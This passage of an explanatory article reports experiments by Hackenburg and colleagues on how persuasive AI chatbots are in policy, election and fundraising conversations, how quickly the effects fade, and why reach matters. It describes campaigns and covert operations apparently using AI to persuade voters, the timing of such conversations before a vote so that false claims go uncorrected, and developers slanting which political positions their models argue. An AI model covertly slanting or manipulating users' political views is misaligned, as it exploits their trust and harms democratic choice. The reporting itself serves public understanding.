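Everyone in these chatbot experiments had agreed to take part, and participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot unless they were paid. People might be less guarded with a chatbot that poses as a fellow citizen, or it might not hold their attention at all.

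The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. In another experiment by the same team, an AI raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

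The number of people reached therefore matters more than persuasive skill. If 1% of voters had such a conversation, average opinion in the electorate would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points some months later. A television claim that reached half the electorate would need to move each viewer by only about a quarter of a point to match the initial effect. A campaign would gain most from holding these conversations in the last days before a vote, when there is little time for the effect to fade or for anyone to correct false claims.

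Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite these reports, but their experiments cannot show how many people reply or change their vote. Labelling messages as AI-written might not help much. In earlier research they cite, such labels did not make messages less persuasive, though they can make a text seem less accurate.

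The demand argument applies least to chatbots that people already choose to use. A propagandist has to find an audience, but a company with a popular chatbot already has users who return with their own questions, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A slight slant, repeated over many conversations, could affect people who would never visit a partisan website and who trust the chatbot because it has answered their other questions correctly.
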